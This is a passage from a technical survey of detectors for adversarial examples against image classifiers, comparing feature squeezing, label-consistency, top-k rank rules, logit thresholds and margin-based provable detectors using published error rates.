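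This resembles a consistency detector, except that it makes the alteration inside the network. It may partly detect mistakes in general, because ordinary false detections can be unstable too. Only 273 of the 4,428 detections in this test came from patches, and Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary false detections complicated the results.

### Where each kind of detector errs

Combining detectors can cover more kinds of attack, but each detector adds its own false positives. Lu and colleagues added a rule to their activation detector that rejects an ImageNet image if the second most likely class has more than half the probability of the top class, which means the top two logits differ by less than about 0.69. They tested the rule on attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the activation detector.

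The rule rejected 95.51% of the DeepFool examples, whose average confidence was 44%. It rejected only 14.26% of the examples from an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, whose average confidence was 77%. It also rejected 10.98% of unattacked images, so it did little better against the second attack than random rejection would have.

The table below shows where errors are most likely. In it, a small margin is one that a mild filter could overcome. The entries for activation detectors on benign inputs are the least certain, because none of these experiments sorted those detectors' false positives by margin.

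| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Benign input | Confidence and margin thresholds produce false positives because the scores look like those of an attack that stopped at the boundary. Consistency detectors do too, when the filter puts the runner-up first. Activation detectors may accept the input if its activations are typical. | Confidence, margin and consistency detectors seldom err, because the top class is well ahead and a mild filter rarely changes the label. Activation detectors may flag an unusual image whose activations are far from typical. |
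| Attacked input | Activation detectors produce false negatives because the attack has changed the activations only slightly. Consistency detectors miss the attack if the original class has too little support to return. Confidence and margin thresholds usually catch it. | Confidence and margin thresholds produce false negatives because the wrong class looks like a clear answer. Consistency detectors miss the attack if the filter can't overcome the wrong class's lead. Activation detectors tend to do better because the activations are more abnormal. |

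## What is lost when only the top label is compared?

A detector that compares only the top labels ignores how much the class probabilities changed. It flags an input when a tiny shift changes the top label, and accepts one when a large shift leaves the label the same. The usual alternative is to add up the absolute change that filtering causes in each class's probability, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold. This total, known as the L1 distance, ranges from 0, when nothing has changed, to 2, when all the probability has moved to classes that had none before.

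| Image | Probabilities before filtering | Probabilities after filtering | Top label | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.504, 0.413, 0.083 | 0.446, 0.469, 0.086 | Changes | 0.12 |
| Confident prediction | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | Stays the same | 0.96 |

The label rule flags the near tie and accepts the confident prediction. A vector rule (one that uses the whole list) with a threshold of 0.5 does the reverse.

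The vector rule is right if the near tie is benign and the confident prediction is an attack that the filter has partly undone. This is plausible because a filter that weakens an adversarial alteration should return probability to the original class, even if that class doesn't become the top label again. But the same numbers could also occur if the filter erased the detail that made a benign photograph clear, or if an attack on an ambiguous picture produced the near tie.

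The vector rule misses a label change only when the original margin was small. For the label to change, the probability the top class loses plus the probability the new top class gains must at least equal that margin, as with logits. Both changes count toward the L1 distance, so the distance is also at least as large as the margin. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule flags every label change on an image whose top class led by more than 50 percentage points.

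It's less clear that a vector rule would have corrected the two errors in Liang and colleagues' fruit pictures. The published scores imply an L1 distance of at least 0.16 for the benign picture that their detector flagged and at least 0.19 for the attacked pineapple that it missed. The true distances could be much larger, because most of the probability lay outside the top three classes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the attacked picture had the larger distance.

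### Feature squeezing

The best-known vector rule comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. A squeezer is a filter that removes detail the classifier shouldn't need, and they used three kinds:

- Bit-depth reduction allows each pixel fewer values. For *i* bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2^*i* − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^*i* − 1 again. One bit leaves only black and white, and five bits leave 32 levels per color channel.
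- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as two pixels by two. This works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.
- Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them, which cancels noise but keeps edges.

The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version, and calculates an L1 distance for each squeezer. Its score is the largest of these distances, on the assumption that different squeezers will undo different attacks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that taking the largest may also raise the false-positive rate, because it selects the squeezer that does the most damage to a benign image. They set the threshold using only benign images, no more than 5% of which exceeded it.

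They tested up to eleven attacks on each dataset, with 100 starting images per attack, and adjusted the attacks to produce high-confidence errors where possible. The table shows the best combination of squeezers for each dataset. Recall covers only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
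| MNIST | 1-bit depth, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, median, non-local | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, median, non-local | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The false-positive rate on ImageNet exceeded the 5% target, perhaps because the threshold was set using only about 450 benign photographs. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, recall fell to 61.88%.

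Recall also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of every type of Carlini-Wagner example, but only 20.8% of the FGSM examples and 55% of those from the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make changes too large for mild squeezers to remove.

The thresholds for color images, 1.14 and 1.21, are surprisingly high. At either one, the detector would accept both images in the first table, including the confident prediction that moved by 0.96. At the MNIST threshold it would flag both. If only two classes share the probability, the L1 distance can exceed 1 only if the label changes, because a class that stays on top has at least half the probability both times. If the probability is spread over more classes, the distance can exceed 1 without a change of label, but on color images feature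 squeezing probably still works much like a stricter label rule. It flags a change of label mainly when the classifier assigns fairly high probability to one class before squeezing and to another after.

That should keep the detector from flagging many benign inputs whose top classes are nearly tied. With a threshold of 1.21, the detector would have flagged the benign fruit picture only if nearly nine-tenths of the probability outside its top three classes had moved elsewhere. The tradeoff is that the detector accepts many attacks that a squeezer only partly undoes.

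Median smoothing is mostly responsible for the high threshold on CIFAR-10. Used alone, it needed a threshold of 1.13 to meet the 5% target, compared with 0.33 for five-bit depth and 0.29 for non-local smoothing. The combined detector applies 1.14 to all three, so to trigger a detection, the two milder squeezers have to change the probabilities three or four times as much as they would alone. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better but left them for future work.

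### What the probabilities hide

The vector rule keeps more information than the label rule, but softmax has already distorted the scores. In the near tie above, the logit movements produced an L1 distance of 0.12. The same movements would produce a distance of only 0.01 in an image with a top class at 98%. A vector rule with a low threshold will therefore still flag benign near ties more readily than clear images.

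*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that find objects or label every pixel. Its error score varied with the network's top probability and with how evenly the probabilities were spread. A fixed threshold would therefore raise many false alarms on benign images with many low-confidence pixels. The paper proposes comparing each score with the average for pixels or objects with similar probabilities and looking for an increase.

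When confidence is near 100%, even a large change in the logits has little effect on either softmax confidence or the L1 distance. For example, if a filter cuts a wrong class's lead over its only rival from 20 logits to 10, the L1 distance is about 0.00009, far below even the MNIST threshold of 0.0029.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* shows the effect with three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A network labeled all three "radio" with 100% confidence, but their logits differed vastly because the attack had run longer on some than on others. In a larger test with 1,000 adversarial examples and 100 attack steps, confidence reached 100% after a few steps while the top logit kept rising. The paper calls such images over-optimized adversarial examples.

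Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, at any confidence level. Adding 100 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so comparing probabilities cannot show that the top logit is abnormally high.

The paper's detector therefore reads the top logit directly. For each class it collects the logits of correctly classified training images and finds the 25th and 75th percentiles, Q₁ and Q₃. It flags an input if the top logit exceeds:

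Q₃ + *k* × (Q₃ − Q₁)

If a class has percentiles of 10 and 14 and *k* is 3, the limit is 26. The limits only have to be calculated once.

With *k* set to 3, it flagged at most 0.07% of benign images on any dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet). The researchers then chose, for each network, the smallest *k* that flagged no benign images, which ranged from 2.2 to 4.9. They chose it using the same training and test images on which they measured that zero rate, so the rate on new images may not be zero.

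The reported success against attacks should be treated with more caution. The paper gives "space covered" as 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for ImageNet. For each class, this is the share of the range from zero to the highest logit any attack reached that lies above the limit. If the limit is 26 and the most extreme attack reaches 130, coverage is 80%, but most attacks could still stop below 26, since an attacker has no reason to spread them evenly over the range. The paper notes that an attacker can cap the logit, and recommends the detector only as a first check that takes little compute. The detector does not help with attacks that stop at a class boundary, but it should rarely flag a benign near tie, since it reacts only to extreme logits.

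### When filters disagree

A single number for each filter also hides which filter to believe. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, measured how nine transformations changed a network's probabilities on ImageNet photographs. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the L1 distance:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

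Here p_i is a class's probability before the transformation and q_i is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it has no upper limit. In the first table, it is about 0.006 for the image with the near tie and about 0.61 for the image with the confident prediction.

Comparing whole vectors did not rescue a badly chosen transformation. Reducing the images to four bits produced an average divergence of 0.062 on benign photographs, but only 0.032 on FGSM examples and 0.014 on examples from the basic iterative method. The attacked images were the more stable ones. (Carlini-Wagner examples averaged 2.602, and the same transformation caught all of them.)

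Liu and colleagues then built AdvJudge, a small neural network that uses all nine divergences to decide whether an image is adversarial. It reached 92% precision and 94% recall, with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation. However, AdvJudge had an advantage over feature squeezing because it was trained on examples of the same three attacks used in the test.

They also examined four of its errors: one benign photograph it flagged and one missed example from each attack. The table compares the divergences of these four images under six transformations with the average for benign photographs. It omits smoothing and a frequency filter because the paper prints identical values for both in all four cases, which may be a copying error. The ninth transformation, bit-depth reduction, had very little effect on any of the four images.

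| Transformation | Average benign photograph | Flagged benign photograph | Missed Carlini-Wagner | Missed FGSM | Missed basic iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.391 | 0.411 | 2.938 | 1.378 | 0.763 |
| Rotation | 0.205 | 2.232 | 0.640 | 0.555 | 0.416 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.056 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.107 | 0.066 |
| Translation | 0.030 | 0.804 | 0.910 | 0.439 | 0.061 |
| Shear | 0.303 | 0.735 | 1.626 | 0.634 | 0.865 |
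| Scaling | 0.032 | 0.745 | 1.584 | 0.196 | 0.022 |

Noise changed the flagged benign photograph about as much as an average one, but rotation changed it about eleven times as much. AdvJudge gave the photograph an adversarial score of 0.998 out of 1. The three missed attacks scored between 0.062 and 0.154, although noise changed all of them more than it changed the benign photograph.

A detector that used only noise, with a threshold of 0.5, would have classified all four images correctly. One that used only rotation could not have caught any of the attacks without also flagging the benign photograph. If a detector used the largest divergence, as feature squeezing does with its distances, any threshold low enough to catch the FGSM or basic iterative example would also have flagged the benign photograph, whose largest value in the table is 2.232.

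These examples don't show that noise is the best transformation, because its average divergence over the whole test was almost the same on benign photographs (0.391) as on FGSM examples (0.392). AdvJudge seems to have learned to treat a large change under noise as a sign of a benign image. Liu and colleagues estimated that the noise divergence contributed by far the most to its decision to accept the Carlini-Wagner example. Four images can't show how common such conflicts are. Liu and colleagues also don't give the class scores, so any of the four might have been a near tie.

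### Comparing the rules on the same images

Xu and colleagues did not test a label rule, but their accuracy figures allow a rough comparison. Median smoothing with a two-by-two window lowered accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so it changed at least 5.5% of their labels. It also restored the correct label to about three-quarters of the attacked images. A label rule using this squeezer would have had a false-positive rate of at least 5.5% and a recall of roughly 75% or more. The vector rule with the same squeezer had a recall of 83.6%, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. The label rule might have matched that recall, because it would also have caught attacked images whose labels changed from one wrong class to another.

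No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two rules against attacks on the same inputs. Recent work tends to use feature squeezing as a baseline for a new detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, uses feature squeezing's L1 distance with only median smoothing and a threshold that allows a 20% false-positive rate on the training data. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) notes that detectors of this kind often depend heavily on threshold tuning.

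The nearest recent evidence comes from Kalita and Singh. In their PGD tests, the share of six alterations that left the label unchanged had an AUROC of 0.761 at a limit of 2/255, 0.774 at 4/255 and 0.709 at 8/255. The full consistency score, which adds the average change in top confidence, had an AUROC higher by 0.068, 0.026 and 0.017. Part of the gain may come from the finer scale, because six alterations allow only seven possible shares and many images tie.

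To measure the change in confidence, Kalita and Singh's score still compares the highest probability before and after an alteration, rather than the full probability vectors. It does this even if the top class changes, so a switch from 90% husky to 90% wolf counts as no change in confidence. They tried replacing this part with half the L1 distance, but reported results only for detecting misclassified benign images. The AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.828, still below the 0.876 of softmax confidence.

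## Does inspecting several top classes reduce the errors?

For ambiguous images, Liang and colleagues suggested inspecting perhaps the five highest-scoring classes instead of only the first. They didn't test the idea or say how to compare the classes. Comparing lists of labels uses more of the classifier's output than comparing one label, and unlike a vector distance, it needs no threshold on the scores. It would even work with a classifier that returns only a ranked list of labels.

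At least two exact rules fit the suggestion:

- **Membership:** accept the input if its top label before filtering is among the top *k* labels after filtering.
- **Overlap:** accept the input if the top-*k* lists before and after filtering share at least *m* classes, in any order.

If *k* and *m* are both 1, each rule is the same as Liang and colleagues' original detector.

### The two fruit pictures

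Liang and colleagues published the top three classes for two of the detector's errors, the benign fruit picture it flagged and the attacked pineapple picture it missed, so these pictures make a convenient first test.

| Image | Top three before filtering | Top three after filtering | Classes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fruit picture | Pineapple 19.55%, lemon 10.85%, jackfruit 9.43% | Lemon 13.79%, pineapple 13.03%, jackfruit 8.03% | 3 |
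| Attacked pineapple | Sea anemone 19.76%, lemon 12.32%, fig 8.17% | Sea anemone 21.83%, coral reef 14.65%, jellyfish 9.29% | 1 |

With *k* = 3, the membership rule accepts the benign picture, because pineapple has only dropped to second place, and the attacked picture, because sea anemone is still first. The overlap rule gets both right if it requires two or three shared classes, but accepts both if it requires only one.

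Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion. Liang and colleagues chose these pictures to illustrate ambiguity, and it is easy to pick a good value of *m* after seeing the lists. The result might not even hold for *k* = 5, the number of classes they had in mind. The membership test would still accept both pictures. But depending on which classes came fourth and fifth, the lists for the attacked pineapple could share one to five classes, and the lists for the benign picture could share three to five.

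The membership rule's failure on the attacked pineapple follows from how the rule works. If filtering leaves the top label unchanged, that label is also in the top three, the top five and any longer list afterwards. The rule therefore accepts every input that the original detector accepts, plus some others. Raising *k* can remove false positives, but it cannot catch an attack that the original detector missed, and it may let more attacks through.

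The overlap rule can accept an image whose top label changed, as with the fruit, or flag one whose top label stayed the same, as with the pineapple. False detections and missed adversarial images could therefore each become more or less common.

### Which false positives would disappear?

Kalita and Singh's condition for a label change extends to the membership rule. For the top class to fall out of the top *k*, at least *k* other classes have to overtake it. Only *k* − 1 classes started in second to *k*th place, so at least one of the overtaking classes started lower than that. The filter must therefore have closed a gap at least as large as the one between the top class and the class in place *k* + 1. If z₍₁₎ is the highest logit before filtering and z₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the logit in place *k* + 1, then:

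z₍₁₎ − z₍ₖ₊₁₎ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

As before, ‖Δ‖ is the size of the whole logit change. The left side is the ordinary margin when *k* = 1, and a larger *k* never makes it smaller.

How much this helps depends on how many classes have scores close to the highest. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 50% for laptop, 49% for notebook computer and at most 0.1% for anything else. The top two differ by only 0.02 in logits, so almost any filter could swap them. But laptop leads the third class by at least 6.2, so inspecting two classes (*k* = 2) instead of one removes nearly all the risk of a false positive, because the rule can then flag the photograph only if the filter moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of at least 4.4.

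The fruit picture has more competing classes. Jackfruit was third with 9.43%, so the fourth class had at most that much, which guarantees a gap of at least 0.73 between pineapple and fourth place, compared with an ordinary margin of 0.59. Pineapple stayed in the top three, but the inequality offers little assurance that it would do so under another filter of similar strength. A photograph that could show any of six terrier breeds might need *k* = 6. No single value suits every image, because one large enough for the terriers is needlessly permissive for the laptop.

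The overlap rule has a different weakness, which affects the clearest images. In the zebra photograph, the 999 classes below zebra had a combined probability of only 0.03%. If several of them have almost the same tiny score, a slight blur could replace the second and third classes while zebra stays far ahead in first place. The two lists would then share one class out of three, as they did for the attacked pineapple, and the rule would flag a photograph that the original detector accepts. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Ignoring classes below some minimum probability could fix the problem, but the detector would then depend on the sizes of the scores again.

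### Attacks that promote the runner-up

The main objection to both rules is that many attacks swap the top class with a close rival, as happens naturally with an ambiguous picture. Suppose an attack changes the top class of a husky photograph from husky to wolf, the original runner-up, and the filter then restores husky to first place. The original detector flags the image. With *k* = 2 or more, the membership rule accepts it if wolf is now second, and the overlap rule accepts it if the lists are otherwise similar.

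How often an attack changes the classifier's label to the class it ranked second for the original image depends on the attack. *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks that aim for any wrong label on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. With the network ResNet-50, the adversarial label had ranked second in 41.10% of FGSM cases and 65.79% of DeepFool cases. If attacks chose among the other 364 classes at random, the figure would be about 0.3%.

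Adding up their percentages gives the share of adversarial labels that had originally stood in second place or anywhere from second to *k*th:

| *k* | FGSM, AlexNet | FGSM, ResNet-50 | DeepFool, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.9% | 41.1% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 43.7% | 58.1% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 73.9% | 92.1% |

If a filter restored the original ranking exactly, the original detector would catch all of these attacks, while the membership rule would miss the proportions of them shown in the table. With the suggested five classes, the rule would miss nearly three-quarters of the FGSM examples on ResNet-50 and more than 90% of the DeepFool examples.

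A real filter may leave part of the alteration in place, which would tend to keep the attacker's class higher than it originally stood and cause more misses, or it may damage the picture, which could push that class down the list and cause fewer. The DeepFool column is also uncertain because the sample may have been as small as 38 images, since all four percentages behind the column match whole-number fractions of 38. If so, the runner-up had 25 successes out of 38, and its true share could plausibly lie between about 50% and 79%.

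Places365 is also a difficult dataset. Even without an attack, ResNet-50 classified only 54.25% of its images correctly. Perhaps the adversarial labels were often close alternatives because so many of the photographs were already ambiguous.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. These should include relatively few hard cases. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to make adversarial examples on one network, then looked at how other networks misclassified them. Of 289,244 successful examples, 59.6% received a label that had been second or third in the attacked network's original ranking, and 71.1% received one that had been second to fifth.

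These figures are close to those for FGSM on ResNet-50, although the datasets, networks and attacks were different. The alterations weren't especially subtle either, since PGD could change each pixel value by up to 38/255. So the objection doesn't depend on ambiguous photographs or tiny changes. (An attack made directly on the network in question has more control over the label, so the shares might differ there.)

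### When the attacker wants a particular label

Both rules should do much better against an attacker who targets an unrelated label. If the attacker picks one of the 364 wrong classes at random, there is only about a 1% chance that the classifier originally ranked it second to fifth. Once a filter has restored the original ranking, the attacker's class will usually be far down the list, so the membership rule will flag the image.

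The overlap rule should also benefit, because a targeted attack replaces more of the list than an untargeted one does. Li and colleagues found the true class among ResNet-50's top five for 84.98% of unattacked photographs and 64.06% of those altered with untargeted FGSM. The figure fell to 9.30% when FGSM targeted a random class and to 0.70% when it targeted the class the network ranked least likely. If a filter restored the original classes, the lists before and after filtering would be very different.

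Requiring an attack to reach high confidence may also push it away from the classes closest to the original. Li and colleagues tried to guess the original class from the adversarial label alone, using a record of how the same attack had changed other images' labels. For FGSM on AlexNet, the first guess was right 15.80% of the time, but this fell to 10.34% when the attack had to reach a probability of 0.6 and to 8.29% when it had to reach 0.9.

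Li and colleagues believe that an attack under this requirement often has to settle on a less obvious class, although they don't report the original ranks of those classes. If they are right, rank rules would lose fewer detections on confident attacks. But those attacks are also harder for a filter to undo, and if the wrong label stays first, the membership rule can't flag the attack for any *k*.

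### Is the trade worthwhile?

Losing a small share of detections would cancel the membership rule's benefit. In Liang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, the original detector raised 295 false alarms and caught 3,899 attacks. The rule could remove at most 295 false alarms, and it would lose more detections than that if the attacker's class stayed in the top *k* after filtering in more than 7.6% of the caught attacks. With *k* = 3, the ranking studies suggest a share several times that, at least for attacks that accept any wrong label.

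However, those tests used equal numbers of attacks and benign images. If only one image in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 76 false alarms for every attack caught. An operator who has to send each alarm to a reviewer might accept losing half the detections to remove most of the alarms, particularly if the attacks do little damage.

Ozbulak and colleagues' results offer some support for that view, because many of the wrong labels were close to the right ones. Among adversarial examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives (130 classes), 84.6% received another label from the same group. For birds (59 classes), the figure was 71.4%. Ozbulak and colleagues describe many of these errors as plausible misclassifications and ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as a successful attack. Attacks that pass the membership rule would mostly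 be of this kind, since the rule accepts only labels that the classifier still ranks highly after filtering.

I don't think this argument carries over to security.

A stop sign and a yield sign are also similar objects with neighboring labels, but a car that confuses them may not stop. Classes that a classifier ranks close together can require very different actions, so an operator would need to know which confusions matter before relaxing the rule.

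### What ranks can't distinguish

A more sophisticated comparison of ranks wouldn't solve the problem, as a hypothetical attack on a clear zebra photograph shows. The attack stops just past the class boundary, and the filter then removes most of its effect.

| Image | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fruit picture | Pineapple 19.55%, lemon 10.85%, jackfruit 9.43% | Lemon 13.79%, pineapple 13.03%, jackfruit 8.03% |
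| Attacked zebra (invented) | Horse 50%, zebra 48%, donkey 1% | Zebra 96%, horse 2%, donkey 1% |

In both rows, the first two classes swap places and the third stays put. The original detector flags both images, while the membership and overlap rules with *k* = 3 accept both. A rule that also considered class order would still treat the images alike, because their top three classes change rank in the same way. Inspecting more classes would help only if the lower ones changed rank differently between the two images.

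The sizes of the scores do separate the two cases. After filtering, lemon leads pineapple by less than one percentage point, or about 0.06 in logits, so the classifier has moved from one weak answer to another. Zebra leads horse by 94 points, or about 3.9 in logits, so a doubtful answer has become a clear one, as should happen when a filter removes an attack from a clear photograph.

The size of the scores won't always distinguish adversarial from benign inputs. If someone attacked the fruit picture and the filter undid the attack, the restored answer would also have a low score, because the picture was ambiguous to begin with. The scores might then be much the same as those for a benign fruit picture that the filter had disturbed.

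### The nearest experiments

No study published through 2026 appears to test the same consistency detector on the same images with both *k* = 1 and a larger *k*. The experiment would need little extra computation, since such a detector already computes every class score before and after filtering. Two older lines of work use several top classes in other ways.

Lu and colleagues, whose detector reads activation patterns, ran one version of their ImageNet tests in which an attack succeeded only if the new label was outside the original top five. They built a variant of DeepFool for this test and designed both versions of the attack to evade the detector. The table gives the share of examples that the network misclassified and the detector accepted, with and without their extra rule for rejecting inputs whose top two classes score too closely.

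| Attack | Activation detector alone | With the runner-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeepFool | 45.26% | 2.32% |
| DeepFool forced outside the top five | 30.08% | 15.52% |

Forcing the label out of the top five made the attack easier for the activation detector to catch, because it required a larger change to the image. It also widened the gap between the top two classes. The runner-up's probability averaged 51% of the top class's, compared with 77% for ordinary DeepFool, so the extra rule caught far fewer examples.

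The detector never compared lists of classes, so these results don't measure the membership or overlap rule. However, they suggest that a membership rule would not complement an activation detector well. The activation detector more often misses attacks that stay within the top five, and the membership rule would tend to accept those attacks too.

*HOLMES* (Wen, 2024) describes a system, finished in 2020, that uses the classifier's highest logits without filtering the image. Small neural networks learn to separate benign from adversarial inputs using the logits from a single run of the classifier. For ImageNet, Wen trained three of these networks, on the 20, 40 and 60 highest logits, partly because learning from all 1,008 of the classifier's outputs would have required too many adversarial examples. The three networks vote, and the operator decides how many votes it takes to flag an image.

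| Votes needed to flag | Benign images flagged | Targeted Carlini-Wagner caught | Untargeted Carlini-Wagner caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 26.6% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Majority | 7.4% | 98.02% | 97.5% |
| All three | 2.4% | 94.82% | 91.5% |

Requiring all three votes keeps the false-positive rate low and still catches more than nine attacks in ten. But the ImageNet test covered only one attack method, the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner at its default setting, and the training examples included the same method. Wen designed the system after noticing that adversarial examples on two smaller datasets tended to have a lower top logit and less variation among the logits than benign images. An ambiguous benign photograph may well have the same logit pattern, though Wen doesn't say how many of the false positives were ambiguous images.

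The results also can't show which number of classes works best, because they combine the votes of all three networks. The closest comparison is with an earlier detector that uses all the logits. On CIFAR-10, HOLMES had an AUROC of 0.9738 and the earlier detector 0.9687. On MNIST, HOLMES had 0.9960 and the earlier detector 0.9965. On these ten-class datasets, HOLMES used the eight and nine highest logits and added a separate detector for each predicted class. The small differences could therefore come from the extra detectors or the voting as easily as from leaving out the lowest logits.

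HOLMES also uses the sizes of the top logits, so its results don't support comparing ranks alone. For any value of *k*, an attacker who knows the rule can alter the input to put suitable classes in first place and elsewhere in the top-*k* list.

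## Does a confidence margin reduce the errors?

Unlike class ranks, the margin reflects the sizes of the classifier's scores. A detector might refuse every input with a small margin, which deliberately rejects benign near ties in exchange for a guarantee about attacks. It might instead try to spare those benign inputs by using the margin to decide how much weight to give a change of label, or by applying a gentler filter when the classifier is unsure.

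### Refusing every small margin

A margin threshold fails against PGD because the attack can raise the wrong class's score far above the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack can't do this if it changes the input little enough and the classifier's scores change slowly enough. The proof requires a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing an input by a Euclidean distance *d* changes the logits by at most L × *d*.

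Suppose an attack of size at most *e* changes an image's label from *a* to *b*. Let *m* be the margin before the attack and *m*′ the margin afterwards.

1. Before the attack, *a* led *b* by at least *m*, because no class was closer to *a* than the runner-up.
2. After the attack, *b* leads *a* by at least *m*′, for the same reason.
3. So *b* has gained at least *m* + *m*′ on *a*.
4. As with a filter, this gain can't exceed √2 times the size of the whole logit change, which is at most L × *e*.

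The result is:

*m* + *m*′ ≤ √2 × L × *e*

A detector has no access to the original image, so it can't compute *m*. But *m* can't be negative, so *m*′ is at most √2 × L × *e*. A detector that rejects every input with a margin up to that value catches every successful attack of size *e* or less, even if the attacker knows the rule.

With L = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. If the original image had a margin of 0.3, the attacked version can have a margin of at most 0.41. If the original margin was above 0.71, no attack of this size can change the label. The detector also rejects every benign image with a margin of 0.71 or less, so its false-positive rate is the share of benign images in that range.

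That share can be large. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1. It refused 10.5% of benign images for attacks of size 0.1, 31.5% for size 0.3, 58.5% for size 0.5 and 95% for size 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35% to 41% for size 0.5, but its results table shows that those figures belong to two approximate detectors.)

The paper compares this with a detector that refuses an image if SortNet's guarantee doesn't rule out a label change within distance *e*. That detector refused 86% of benign images at size 0.5. The difference between the two detectors is odd because, by the paper's formula, an image's guaranteed distance is its margin divided by √2 × L, which makes their rules identical. The comparison detector probably relies on a looser bound, so the result is of little use for judging whether the margin is a better signal.

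### Ordinary networks

For an ordinary network, any provable L is so large that the detector would reject almost every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs its own short attack on the submitted input, staying within distance *e*, and measures how the margin changes.

Under the published rule, the detector refuses an input exactly when its own attack removes the top class's lead. Let *q* be the input's margin and *q*′ the lead that its top class still has after the attack, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The estimate of √2 × L × *e* is then *q* − *q*′, and the detector refuses the input if *q* + *q*′ is no larger than this estimate, which happens only when *q*′ is zero or negative.

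The detector catches nearly every attack because an image whose label was changed by an attack of size *e* lies within distance *e* of the original, which has a different label, so a good search should find a label change. But a benign image for which the classifier scores two labels almost equally also has a different label nearby. The false-positive rate should therefore be close to the share of benign images whose label an attack of that size could change. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a size of 1.0, the detector refused 54.8% of benign photographs, while two attacks of that size succeeded on 45.8% and 70.3%.

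A second version also moves the input in the opposite direction, toward a point where its top class has a larger margin, and uses the distance to that point. The table rows marked "estimated L" come from this version.

| Classifier and images | Detector | Attack size | Attacks caught | Benign inputs refused | Attacks provably caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | Known L | 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
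| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Estimated L | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Estimated L | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | — |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Estimated L | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | A²D | 0.1 | 89.5% | 11.2% | None |

Only SortNet has a full guarantee. The 78.8% and 63.0% are the shares of test attacks for which the estimate of L was high enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the original image, so an operator can't know which refusals the proof covers. The share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to reach the largest possible wrong-class margin, the provable share on CIFAR-10 at size 0.1 fell from 75.0% to 8.5%, although the detector still caught every example. A higher estimate of L restored the share to 77.5%. Detections outside the provable share are supported only by experiments,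 as are all the results for A²D, a rival detector that measures how much change an input needs to cross a class boundary.

The 3.6% false-positive rate is the most attractive figure in the table, but it applies to extremely small attacks. In a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 can change about 650 of the 150,528 color values by one step out of 255. An attack that changed every value by 8 steps would have a size of about 12. At a size of 1.0, the detector refused 26.6% of benign photographs and caught 99.3% of attacks, while A²D refused 11.2% and caught 93.1%. Which is better at that size depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the change to each pixel value instead of the total distance. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255, their detector caught every attack but refused 90.5% of benign images.

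A small margin can be a warning sign when the perturbation limit is very small, because the attack has less room to raise the wrong class's score. It failed as a warning sign against PGD with a limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attacks designed to maximize the margin both fooled the classifier and passed the second detector, and at most 2.8% passed the simpler one.

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, reduced false positives much more than any change to the detector. On CIFAR-10, they fell from 93.6% to 32.2% at size 0.5, and from 29.9% to 7.6% at size 0.1. The retrained classifier put fewer benign images close to a boundary, so the same rule refused fewer of them. Operators who can't retrain the classifier won't get this improvement.

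### When does a changed label mean something?

Consistency detectors have a different problem. If a mild filter changes an image's label, the operator needs to know whether benign images with the same margin often do that too. Kalita and Singh provide a margin threshold above which they rarely do. They avoid the need for a Lipschitz constant by measuring how far mild alterations actually move the logits:

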